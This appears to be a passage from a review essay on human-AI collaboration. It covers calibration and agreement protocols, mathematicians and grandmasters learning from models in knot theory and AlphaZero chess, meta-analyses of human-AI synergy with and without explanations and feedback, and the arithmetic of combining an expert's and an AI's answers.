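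Conversation calibration is a demanding condition for a doctor to meet. Even if she and the model each use only ten levels of probability, there are 100 possible pairs of answers in a round. If 1,000 patients were spread evenly over these pairs, each pair would cover ten patients. If the true rate of disease for one pair were 70%, the share of its ten patients with the disease would typically differ from that rate by about 14 percentage points. Neither she nor the researchers could tell from ten patients whether she was calibrated. The two agreement papers by Collina and colleagues are theoretical and do not test whether people meet the condition.

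Software might be able to correct her numbers. Shi and colleagues describe a report that is distorted in two ways:

report = 0.5 + c × (p − 0.5) + λ × (q − 0.5)

Here p is the speaker's honest probability and q is the probability the other side has just given. A value of c above 1 means overconfidence, and a positive λ pulls the report towards q. Suppose a doctor believes 0.70 but reports 0.65 because the model has just given 0.40 (c = 1 and λ = 0.5). If she always distorts her view in the same way, software can recover the 0.70 after training on enough of her reports and the outcomes. People are rarely this consistent, and the correction would need new data if her habits changed.

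In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) make no assumptions about how the person behaves. They object that agreement protocols treat both sides as equals, although the person is responsible for the decision and can stop whenever she likes. In their method, she lists the answers she considers possible, and the AI replies with its own list. As the true answers come in, the software adjusts how inclusive the AI's lists are. It aims to keep two kinds of failure below rates the user has chosen: dropping a right answer that the person had listed, and failing to add one that she had missed.

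They tested the method on medical diagnosis, with a language model playing the human, and on picture puzzles, with people recruited online. Both failure rates stayed close to their targets, and changing the targets shifted people's accuracy in a predictable direction. This is better evidence about people than the maze tests, although the participants were not specialists. The guarantee covers the AI's list, not the person's final choice, and a list of every possible disease would satisfy it but would not help anyone make a diagnosis.

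An expert will also stop long before 1,000 rounds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a formal model of a person checking a language model's statement, allows her a fixed number of questions to reflect limited attention and fatigue. Requests for clarification count towards that number, and the protocol rejects any statement she hasn't accepted by the end. This protects her from agreeing out of exhaustion, but the protocol may also reject true statements because she has run out of questions.

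Experts can break the rules for teachers, for example by using the same concept name in different senses, as the fraud analysts may have done. A dermatologist may also know that two moles differ without being able to name one feature that separates them.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert can help a model learn the wrong lesson if the recorded outcomes are misleading. A forecaster calibrated to the pneumonia records described by Caruana and colleagues has to give patients with asthma a lower risk of death. A doctor who insisted that asthma is dangerous would appear miscalibrated, and an agreement protocol would reward her for moving her estimates towards the model's. She would be right about what could happen to these patients without the extra care they received, but the records contain no patients with asthma who went without it.

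## What experts learn from the model

Experts add their knowledge to a model by correcting it, but they can also learn from it when an explanation draws their attention to something they did not know. The best evidence comes from pure mathematics and chess, where experts had time to study what a model had found and a reliable way to check whether it was right.

### A relation between two kinds of measurement

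A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that don't change when someone bends or stretches the loop without cutting it. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra, and mathematicians knew of very few links between the two. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to look for a new one.

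Researchers guessed that a knot's geometry might predict its signature, an algebraic invariant that is always an even whole number. To test this, they trained a network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. On knots outside its training data, the network was right 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%, and it was never wrong by more than 2. This made the guess worth pursuing, but the network's answers alone did not show how the geometry and the signature were related.

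The researchers then calculated an attribution for each measurement xᵢ:

rᵢ = (1/n) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

L is the network's loss, and the sum runs over the n knots in the dataset. The score is the average size of the input gradient, so it is high if small changes in the measurement tend to change the loss a lot.

Three measurements stood out, all describing a tube around the knot. In hyperbolic geometry, which applies to most knots, the surface of this tube unrolls into a flat parallelogram. One side, λ, runs once along the knot, and the other, μ, runs once around the string. Because μ is a complex number, it counts as two measurements. A new network given only these three measurements was as accurate as the original.

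The result shows that the three measurements hold nearly all the information about the signature that the first network used. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) goes too far in calling it "undoubtedly decisive evidence" that they hold almost all the information about the signature, because both networks were still wrong about a fifth of the time and another measurement later turned out to matter.

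The mathematicians combined the three measurements into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ × Re(μ) / |μ|²

Re means the real part of a complex number. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. It turned out to be roughly twice the signature, and a simple linear model that used only the slope also reached 78%. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give these two examples:

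| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | Twice the signature | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0 | 1.83 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −16 | 2.61 |

### The conjecture that failed

A mathematician needs to know how large the gap can get. The first conjecture was that the volume of the space around the knot, measured in hyperbolic geometry, limits it:

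|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants that have to work for every knot. Several large datasets supported the conjecture. To try to disprove it, the mathematicians then built about 36,000 knots of a special form, closed braids, and found counterexamples.

Davies and colleagues explain in their proof paper how such a conjecture can fail. Suppose three strands of a knot run side by side in the same direction, and full twists are added to them one after another. Each twist lowers the slope by about 9 but lowers twice the signature by only about 8, so the gap between them grows by about 1. After 100 twists, the gap is around 100, give or take a fixed amount. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists are added, so the gap eventually exceeds the right-hand side of the conjecture.

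Twisting does change another measurement, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop that cannot shrink to a point. This measurement was among the next highest in the attribution. The mathematicians used it to revise the conjecture, and then proved the new version:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

For the heavily twisted knots, the injectivity radius shrinks and the limit rises along with the gap. For most knots, the radius is not particularly small, so the limit stays useful. The proof shows that a suitable c exists but doesn't give its value, though the calculations suggest 0.3 may be enough.

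The failure shows a weakness of learning from a model's successes. Davies and colleagues point out that what a network learns applies only to the kind of data it was trained on, and heavily twisted knots are rare among random ones. Adding more random knots would probably have made the false conjecture look more convincing. Finding where it might fail required people who understood knots.

### How much the network contributed

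Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, divides the knot case into eleven steps and finds that only two used machine learning: establishing that the signature was predictable, and narrowing the measurements down to three. People or conventional software did the rest. He argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough, since there were only a dozen inputs and the relation was fairly simple. He also objects to the claim that the network guided intuition, because it only indicated which features seemed important.

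*Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) is more favourable, calling the theorem perhaps the most impressive result of machine learning in knot theory so far. Davis did not test his alternative. A linear regression on the raw measurements might have missed a relation that involves division by |μ|², although a more flexible statistical method could well have found it. But this dispute is about how much credit deep learning deserves. The mathematicians learned where to look from a fitted model, and they would still have done so if the model had been simpler.

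Davis accepts that deep learning mattered more in the other case that Davies and colleagues report, which concerned a 40-year-old conjecture about pairs of rearrangements of a list, such as two ways to order nine objects. Each pair has a graph, with up to 362,880 nodes in this study, and a short polynomial. According to the conjecture, the graph determines the polynomial. A network predicted the polynomials fairly well. The attributions gave unexpected weight to the edges for swaps that involve the first or last position, although these edges were not marked in the network's input. This led the mathematicians to split each graph into two parts and prove a formula for calculating the polynomial from the parts. The formula needs a particular way of splitting the graph, so the original conjecture remained open.

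*Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) argues that deep learning helps most with intuitive work, such as spotting patterns, guessing where counterexamples lie and choosing what to calculate next. The knot case supports the claim about spotting patterns, but in that case the mathematicians themselves guessed where the counterexamples were.

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) observes that only the proof, not the network, justifies the knot theorem. An unfaithful explanation is therefore much less dangerous here than in XIL. If the attribution had picked out the wrong measurements, the mathematicians might have wasted months, but they would not have proved a false theorem.

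### Finding new ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many concepts human players use can be read from the network, even though AlphaZero never studied human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players did not already use and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

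The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, AlphaZero's search produced its chosen line of play and some worse lines. The network turned every position along these lines into a long list of numbers, z. The software then looked for a list of weights, v, that made the weighted sum v · z higher along the chosen line than along a worse one, or lower if the plan worked by avoiding something. It favoured solutions in which most weights were zero. The resulting v represented one concept, and other positions that fit it served as examples.

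Most of these candidates were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability:** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped significantly less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
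- **Novelty:** They tried to rebuild each v from patterns in the network's response to AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in its response to human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both stages. The novelty filter compares only games, so a grandmaster might still recognise an idea that seldom comes up in human play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that parts of one concept were individually familiar, but say that the combination was new.

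The concepts are subtle. In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop two squares past the good square where it would naturally develop, provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then brings the bishop back to that square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so the detour is not the waste of time it appears to be. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if Black had not advanced the pawn.

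### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

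| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, though one solved only one more puzzle than before. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept.

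The paper gives this average a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But 0.12 looks too small. The changes are whole numbers, positive for eight concepts, zero for three and negative for two. With an average of 0.85, their standard error must be at least 0.3. The gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of improvement but much weaker than the paper suggests.

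Schut and colleagues mention other possible explanations for the improvement, such as that the new puzzles were easier or that the players had learned to look for strange moves. They think the second is less likely with grandmasters, who look for unusual ideas all the time. But a player who had just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising solutions would have good reason to reject the natural move in the next puzzle, whatever concept it illustrated. Practice with this kind of puzzle could have had a similar effect.

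When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared concept examples with random positions. A similar comparison could have separated these explanations, but they describe none for the grandmasters. Half of the players could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions for the same length of time. If the other half, who studied the concept examples, still improved more, the concepts would probably be the reason.

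The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. In the final phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, and Schut and colleagues count those answers as wrong. The players may have understood the new idea but trusted their old habits more. The published results don't include a later test of whether the players remembered the concepts or used them in their own games.

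### Learning in both directions

The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero without teaching it anything. Reciprocal human-machine learning aims to have people and models learn from each other over time. *Reciprocal Human Machine Learning (RHML)*, by Schwartz, Te'Eni and Yahav, bases this on how people learn in pairs, including Havruta, a Jewish tradition in which two people study a text together. In XIL the expert mainly corrects the model, whereas in reciprocal learning the expert and the model give each other feedback on the same task, and both adjust before the next cycle.

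*Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (2023) describes a system called Fusion that works this way. Its developers built it through two case studies of online forums, one on drug trafficking and one on hacker attacks, in which specialists and models learned together to classify messages. They then ran two experiments that tracked how both the people and the models learned over eight cycles. *Detecting terrorist influencers using reciprocal human-machine learning* applies the approach to 6,000 posts from darknet forums linked to jihadist groups.

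Studies that follow both the expert and the model over several cycles improve on those that measure only the model. But if an analyst and a model agree more often after eight cycles, the analyst may have learned something, or she may have adopted the model's mistakes. Testing her without the model on new messages with reliable labels would distinguish the two.

### Why it worked in mathematics and chess

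The mathematicians and grandmasters could check the model's suggestions themselves. A proof settles whether a theorem is true. Most chess positions have no such proof, but players can follow AlphaZero's continuation and see what happens if they play the natural move instead. These experts also had time to check, since a mathematician can spend weeks on a conjecture and the grandmasters analysed each puzzle in depth.

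A doctor on a busy ward often has none of these advantages. In the pneumonia records, asthma looked like a sign of lower risk, and a doctor who treated that pattern as a discovery would have learned something false and dangerous. The pattern was really in the data, just as the first knot conjecture fit the random knots, but she could not have constructed a counterexample at her desk. To find the error, she would have needed to know how the hospital had treated those patients, or to wait for new evidence.

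Doctors can still learn from models, but more slowly. A surprising explanation can suggest a hypothesis, but researchers must test it on patients from other hospitals or in a trial before doctors have reason to change a treatment.

### When the system writes the proof

In 2021, the network gave the mathematicians little more than an accuracy figure and a ranking of measurements. They had to invent the slope, find the flaw in their conjecture and write the proof themselves. By the end, they understood the result thoroughly. By 2026, AI systems could produce whole proofs, so the expert's job is now to choose the problem, check that the system has proved the statement she meant, and look for errors in the argument.

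Software can do part of the checking if someone translates the proof into a formal language, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches the original question. People may not learn much even from a correct proof, because a mathematician can verify every line of a long argument without seeing why the result holds or where else the idea would work.

Researchers could use a method like the chess study's to test whether mathematicians learn from machine-written proofs. They could give one group a proof to study and tell another only that the theorem is true, then ask both to solve a related problem without the system. If both groups did equally well, the proof would have established the theorem without measurably improving its readers' ability.

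## Whether the pair judges better than its better member

The mathematicians and grandmasters worked alone once they had studied what a model had found. A doctor or fraud analyst more often decides each case with the model's prediction on the screen, so it matters whether the two together judge better than either alone. In experiments so far, the pair has on average done better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two. However, almost all of these experiments gave people a model's advice without letting them correct the model.

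### Measuring synergy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, express synergy as a formula:

synergy = P(person with AI) − max(P(person alone), P(AI alone))

P can be any measure of performance, such as the percentage of right answers, and "max" takes the higher of the two values. Augmentation leaves out the AI's own performance:

augmentation = P(person with AI) − P(person alone)

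Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with results from Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

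In the hotel experiment, people judged 55% of reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI's help, but they would have got 73% right by accepting all of the AI's answers. In the bird experiment, the AI was no more accurate than it had been on the hotel reviews, but people were much better at the task, and together they scored higher than either did alone.

The result also depends on the measure. A hospital might prefer a pair that is slightly less accurate than the AI if the doctor catches rare mistakes that could kill a patient. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measures that weight errors by their severity, and a pair could show synergy on such a measure but not on accuracy.

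Researchers often combine studies that use different measures by converting each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the pair averaged 2.3 points lower than its better member. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

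### When the AI is about as accurate as the people

Researchers had often reported that explanations improve people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that in eight such studies, people working with the AI never did better than the AI alone. In one study, people alone spotted 51.1% of deceptive reviews, the AI alone spotted 87.0%, and the two together spotted 74.6%. When the AI is that much better, people can improve just by agreeing with it more often, so an explanation that persuades them to agree will seem to help.

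Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, who were online workers. The three tasks were to classify 50 beer reviews as positive or negative, to classify 50 book reviews the same way, and to answer 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of each set of reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the logic questions.

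About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words LIME identified as important, either for the AI's answer only or for both possible answers. For the law questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments because no automatic method gave reasonable ones. Participants learned the right answer after each case. On the reviews, they also earned a bonus if they were more accurate than the AI.

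All the assisted groups beat both people alone and the AI alone on average. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. People who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Adding explanations made no significant difference on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them.

The overall scores combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. These effects can cancel out even if they differ in size. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of 1 percentage point on those makes up for a loss of about 5 on the other eight.

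Explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy on book reviews by 5% in cases where the AI was wrong, which does not fit the abstract's claim that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants could easily see the AI's mistakes about books and learned to rely on it less. In a sample of participants' comments, 30% of those who had read book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who had answered law questions. The results for wrong advice come from only eight reviews of each kind and seven law questions, so a different set of mistakes could have produced a different pattern.

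In another version, the software explained only the AI's answer when the AI was confident, and both possible answers when it was not. People then agreed with the AI less often in the uncertain cases, as the researchers had hoped, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. One possible reason is that the AI was right on most of the reviews it was less confident about (18 of 25 for each kind of review). People who became more doubtful about all 25 therefore had more chances to reject a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

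### The average over 106 experiments

The kind of synergy Bansal and colleagues found is not typical. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, with 370 effects in total because many experiments tested several conditions or used several measures.

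On average, people performed better with AI than without it (g = 0.64), but the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The results varied widely. Among the 315 effects that measured the accuracy of decisions, the combination outperformed the better of the two in 140 and did worse in 175. The next table shows how this difference, called synergy, varied on average between groups of effects.

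| Group | Effects | Average synergy (g) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 |
| Making a decision | 336 | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or picture | 34 | +0.19 (not significant) |
| AI gave an explanation | 142 | −0.25 |
| AI gave no explanation | 228 | −0.21 |

How well the pair does compared with its better member depends most on which of the two was better alone. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This would fit the results for birds and hotel reviews, though the meta-analysis did not test it.

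Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a detectable difference. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to focus less on both. But the experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks, participants and models, so this comparison could easily miss a benefit of explanations in particular settings.

The formula's choice of baseline also makes synergy slightly harder to find. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score a little higher by luck, and the pair then has to beat that higher score. This matters most in small studies where the two are close, and should have little effect when one is clearly better.

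### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They object that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten papers included outcome feedback (being told the right answer), usually after every case.

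Suppose an AI labels the review "wickedly good beer" as negative and highlights "wickedly". A reader who learns that the review was positive can work out that the AI misreads this kind of praise, and ignore it next time. Without feedback, she might take the highlighted word as a good reason. (The review is invented.)

The reanalysis gives these estimates of synergy, with 95% intervals in brackets:

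| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Only those with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

When the AI gave explanations but participants got no feedback on the right answers, the pair clearly did worse than its better member. With both explanations and feedback, the pair's estimated advantage is positive, but the interval includes zero. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

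This is weaker evidence than an experiment that gives feedback to half of its participants, and none of the 74 papers reported one. The positive estimate in the last row is based on only 24 effects. One of the studies that gave feedback was by Bansal and colleagues, whose participants did no better with explanations than with the AI's confidence alone. That study may have found synergy because the researchers chose an AI about as accurate as the participants. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each study characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the pattern stayed the same. But those characteristics include only whether the participants or the AI did better alone, not by how much.

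Some of the counts also need checking. The reanalysis has 172 effects with explanations, compared with 142 in the original, although Berger and colleagues say they used the original coding for explanations. Their main text mentions ten papers with feedback, but their list has eleven.

Berger and colleagues point out that their estimate could also be too low. Most studies reported only an average over all cases, including early ones from before participants had learned anything. In three studies with results for each case, people moved towards the better-performing AI over time when they had useful information about its performance.

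Even if feedback works as well as Berger and colleagues hope, many experts would not get it in time. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether a shadow was cancer, and may never hear about patients who go to another hospital. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that feedback helps less when it is late or unreliable.

### Generative AI

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, asked the same questions about generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, but the results are similar:

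| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation | 0.64 (370 effects) | 0.53 (1,955 effects) |
| Synergy | −0.23 (370 effects) | −0.35 (171 effects) |

Unlike the 2024 review, the new one also accepted experiments that had not measured the AI alone, so only 171 of its 1,955 effects (about 9%) can be used to calculate synergy. The rest don't show whether the person should have left the task to the AI. The 171 effects come from 54 experiments. Leaving out eight with unusual results reduces the average loss from 0.35 to 0.20, which is still significant.

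This time, explanations were associated with more augmentation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory because they tested many characteristics one at a time and did not correct for the number of tests. Experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways that helped people.

More augmentation would not show that explanations help people recognise an AI's mistakes. If explanations had persuaded people in the hotel experiment to accept every answer from the AI, their accuracy would have risen from 55% to 73%, an augmentation of 18 points with no synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues report a link between explanations and augmentation, but not between explanations and synergy.

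For this meta-analysis, AI agents searched for papers, decided which ones to include, and extracted the numbers. They repeat the process as new studies appear. The researchers checked 30 papers themselves at each of three stages, which they describe as a sanity check. A second agent, built on a model from a different company, agreed with 90% of the inclusion decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30 papers.

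These checks are encouraging but small, and two language models may make the same mistakes. The new result resembles the earlier one, which people compiled by hand, and this gives some reassurance about the overall averages. It is less reassuring about the finding on explanations, which depends on agents having correctly recorded whether each AI gave an explanation.

### What explanations add to advice

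Researchers can measure what explanations add by comparing people who see an AI's advice alone with people who see the same kind of advice and an explanation. Haag (2026) combined studies of this type in the meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). It covers 27 articles in which people chose among set options.

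People who received AI advice with explanations did better on average than people who received no help, but only slightly better than people who received advice alone. The second comparison, which included 7,706 participants, is more relevant here because the first doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the AI's answer.

The small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning how likely its methods or reporting were to distort the result, and found that studies with a higher risk reported larger improvements. This is a reason to give more weight to the lower-risk studies, though it doesn't show that bias caused the larger improvements.

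Haag also compared three kinds of explanation: attributions, similar cases, and small changes to the input that would have changed the answer. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on performance. An expert correcting a model can use these formats in quite different ways, but people who only receive advice seem to do about equally well with each.

### An experiment in which the pair did better

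Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a case of synergy in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. In a classroom game, 69 people managed the stock of three products, using real sales data from a clothing company. They lost sales if they ordered too little and paid for storage if they ordered too much. A standard algorithm recommended an order in each period, but it assumed that demand was stable and that every order would arrive.

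The score is the profit as a share of what a shop would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over.

| Who made the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| The standard algorithm | 0.376 |
| A language model that saw the algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| A person who saw the algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A person who also saw the language model's recommendation and reasons | 0.534 |
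| The language model, with written guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who saw the language model's recommendation and reasons scored about 10% higher than the better of the person and the language model working separately (p = 0.0001). They seem to have added knowledge that the model sometimes failed to use. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm still counted them as on their way. The language model sometimes failed to account for this, and participants ordered more than it recommended. In another game, participants ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached.

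The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the model's reasons, because no group saw its recommendation without the reasons. The "person alone" also had the algorithm's help, so the result shows the benefit of adding a language model to an existing system rather than to unaided judgement. The participants were not professional stock managers.

An average gain can also arise when nobody outperforms both the AI and their own unaided work. Suppose one manager scores 70 alone, another scores 90, and the AI scores 80. If the first copies the AI and the second ignores it, they score 80 and 90, or 85 on average. The managers average 80 alone and the AI also scores 80, so the formula gives a synergy of 5, even though neither manager beat both the AI and her own unaided score.

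Baek and colleagues tried to rule this out by estimating how much individuals gained over the better of their own score and the AI's. The average gain was 0.048 for the first product, −0.012 for the second and 0.022 for the third. Only the first was clearly different from zero.

They also calculated the smallest share of people who must have gained. Nobody played the same product both with and without the language model, so they compared different groups:

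share who gained ≥ maximum over t of [Fₐ(t) − F_b(t)]

Fₐ(t) is the share of people for whom neither their own score nor the AI's exceeds t, and F_b(t) is the share who score at most t when working with the AI. If Fₐ(0.5) is 70% and F_b(0.5) is 40%, at least 30% of people scored higher working with the AI than either they or the AI did alone.

By this method, at least 60%, 30% and 36% of people gained on the three products. Baek and colleagues note that none of the 95% intervals includes zero. But the formula uses the largest gap, which cannot be negative, and each group had only about 20 people. Even if working with the AI made no difference, chance would often produce a gap of ten percentage points or more. The average gain is therefore better supported than the claim that a substantial share of people gained on every product.

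### How much of this evidence concerns correction

Neither Vaccaro and colleagues nor Berger and colleagues recorded whether participants could correct the model, so there is no exact count of experiments that allowed it. The details they did record suggest there were very few. For 350 of the 370 effects in the 2024 meta-analysis, people saw the AI's output either while deciding or after making a first decision of their own. Participants completed only one session for 332 of the effects, and none of the 370 came from routine work.

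One experiment in that meta-analysis comes close to the correction loop. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2021) in which physical therapists looked at an AI's analysis of a patient and gave it feedback on the features it used. The AI's new assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without the feedback and 75% for the therapists alone. This synergy came from experts correcting what the AI based its answers on. However, Vaccaro and colleagues describe the feedback as improving the assessment of the same patient, and they do not mention repeated retraining.

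In the inventory game, people could also correct the language model through written guidance. Every four periods they could tell it what to take into account, and it used this in later orders. The model scored 0.464 with guidance, no better than the 0.482 it scored without it. People helped much more by changing the orders themselves. Guidance might have worked better if it had been more frequent or if the model had followed it more closely.

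The meta-analyses therefore mainly cover cases where an AI gives advice or explanations and a person decides whether to accept them. They are relevant to XIL only indirectly, because an explanation could persuade an expert to accept a mistake she should correct.

In the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, explanations seemed to help most when people learned the right answer after each case. This suggests a further difficulty for XIL, where the expert usually supplies the answer and the software treats it as correct. She can see how the model responds to her correction, but not whether she was right.

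A direct test of synergy in XIL would need four measurements on the same new cases: the expert alone, the model before correction, the model after correction, and the expert with the corrected model. Suppose they score 80%, 85%, 90% and 88%. The pair beats both the expert and the original model, so a study that didn't test the corrected model alone would report synergy, even though that model scores 2 points higher than the pair.

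## When a joint judgement can beat both, and the limits of merging

A pair that decides each case by choosing between the expert's answer and the AI's can gain only where exactly one answer is right. Simple arithmetic shows how often that can happen and how well the pair would have to choose to beat both. A pair does best when its members make different mistakes, so correcting a model to reason like its expert may reduce the possible gain by making their mistakes more alike.

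### The arithmetic of two judges

Suppose an expert and an AI each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent, meaning a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more or less likely. Both are then wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions, so someone who always knew whose answer to take would be right on the other 96%.

Nobody chooses that well, but the pair can beat both members by picking the right answer in just over half of their disagreements. The two disagree on 32% of questions, and settling each of those by coin toss would leave the pair at 80%.

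The task is much harder if the AI is right 95% of the time:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert right** | 76% | 4% |
| **Expert wrong** | 19% | 1% |

If the expert always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's, the pair would now get 99% of questions right. The two disagree on 23% of questions, and the AI is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, so the pair beats the AI only if the expert picks the right side in more than 83% of them. An expert who picked correctly in three quarters of them would bring the pair to about 93%, two points below the AI alone.

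In practice, people and AI systems often find the same cases hard. Error correlation (ρ) measures this on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that both are wrong on exactly the same questions. If the human's error rate is e_H and the AI's is e_A, then:

P(both wrong) = e_H × e_A + ρ × √(e_H(1 − e_H) × e_A(1 − e_A))

| Expert and AI alone | Error correlation | They disagree on | Perfect choice gives | Right side needed in more than |
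|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 0 | 32% | 96% | 50% of disagreements |
| 80% and 80% | 0.4 | 19% | 90% | 50% |
| 80% and 80% | 0.8 | 6% | 83% | 50% |
| 80% and 95% | 0 | 23% | 99% | 83% |
| 80% and 95% | 0.2 | 20% | 97% | 88% |
| 80% and 95% | 0.4 | 16% | 95.5% | 97% |

In the last row, the expert can correct the AI on only one question in 200. To beat the AI, she would have to find those questions while almost never overruling it when it is right.

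*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares committees of three people, who were right on 62.5% of items, with an AI that was right on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 87% accuracy. The errors had a correlation of 0.41, so perfect choice would have given only 78% to 79%. For two AI models, the correlation was 0.60 and perfect choice would have given 74.9%. The people therefore had more to add than a second model did, provided somebody could tell when they were right.

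### Combining answers without explanations

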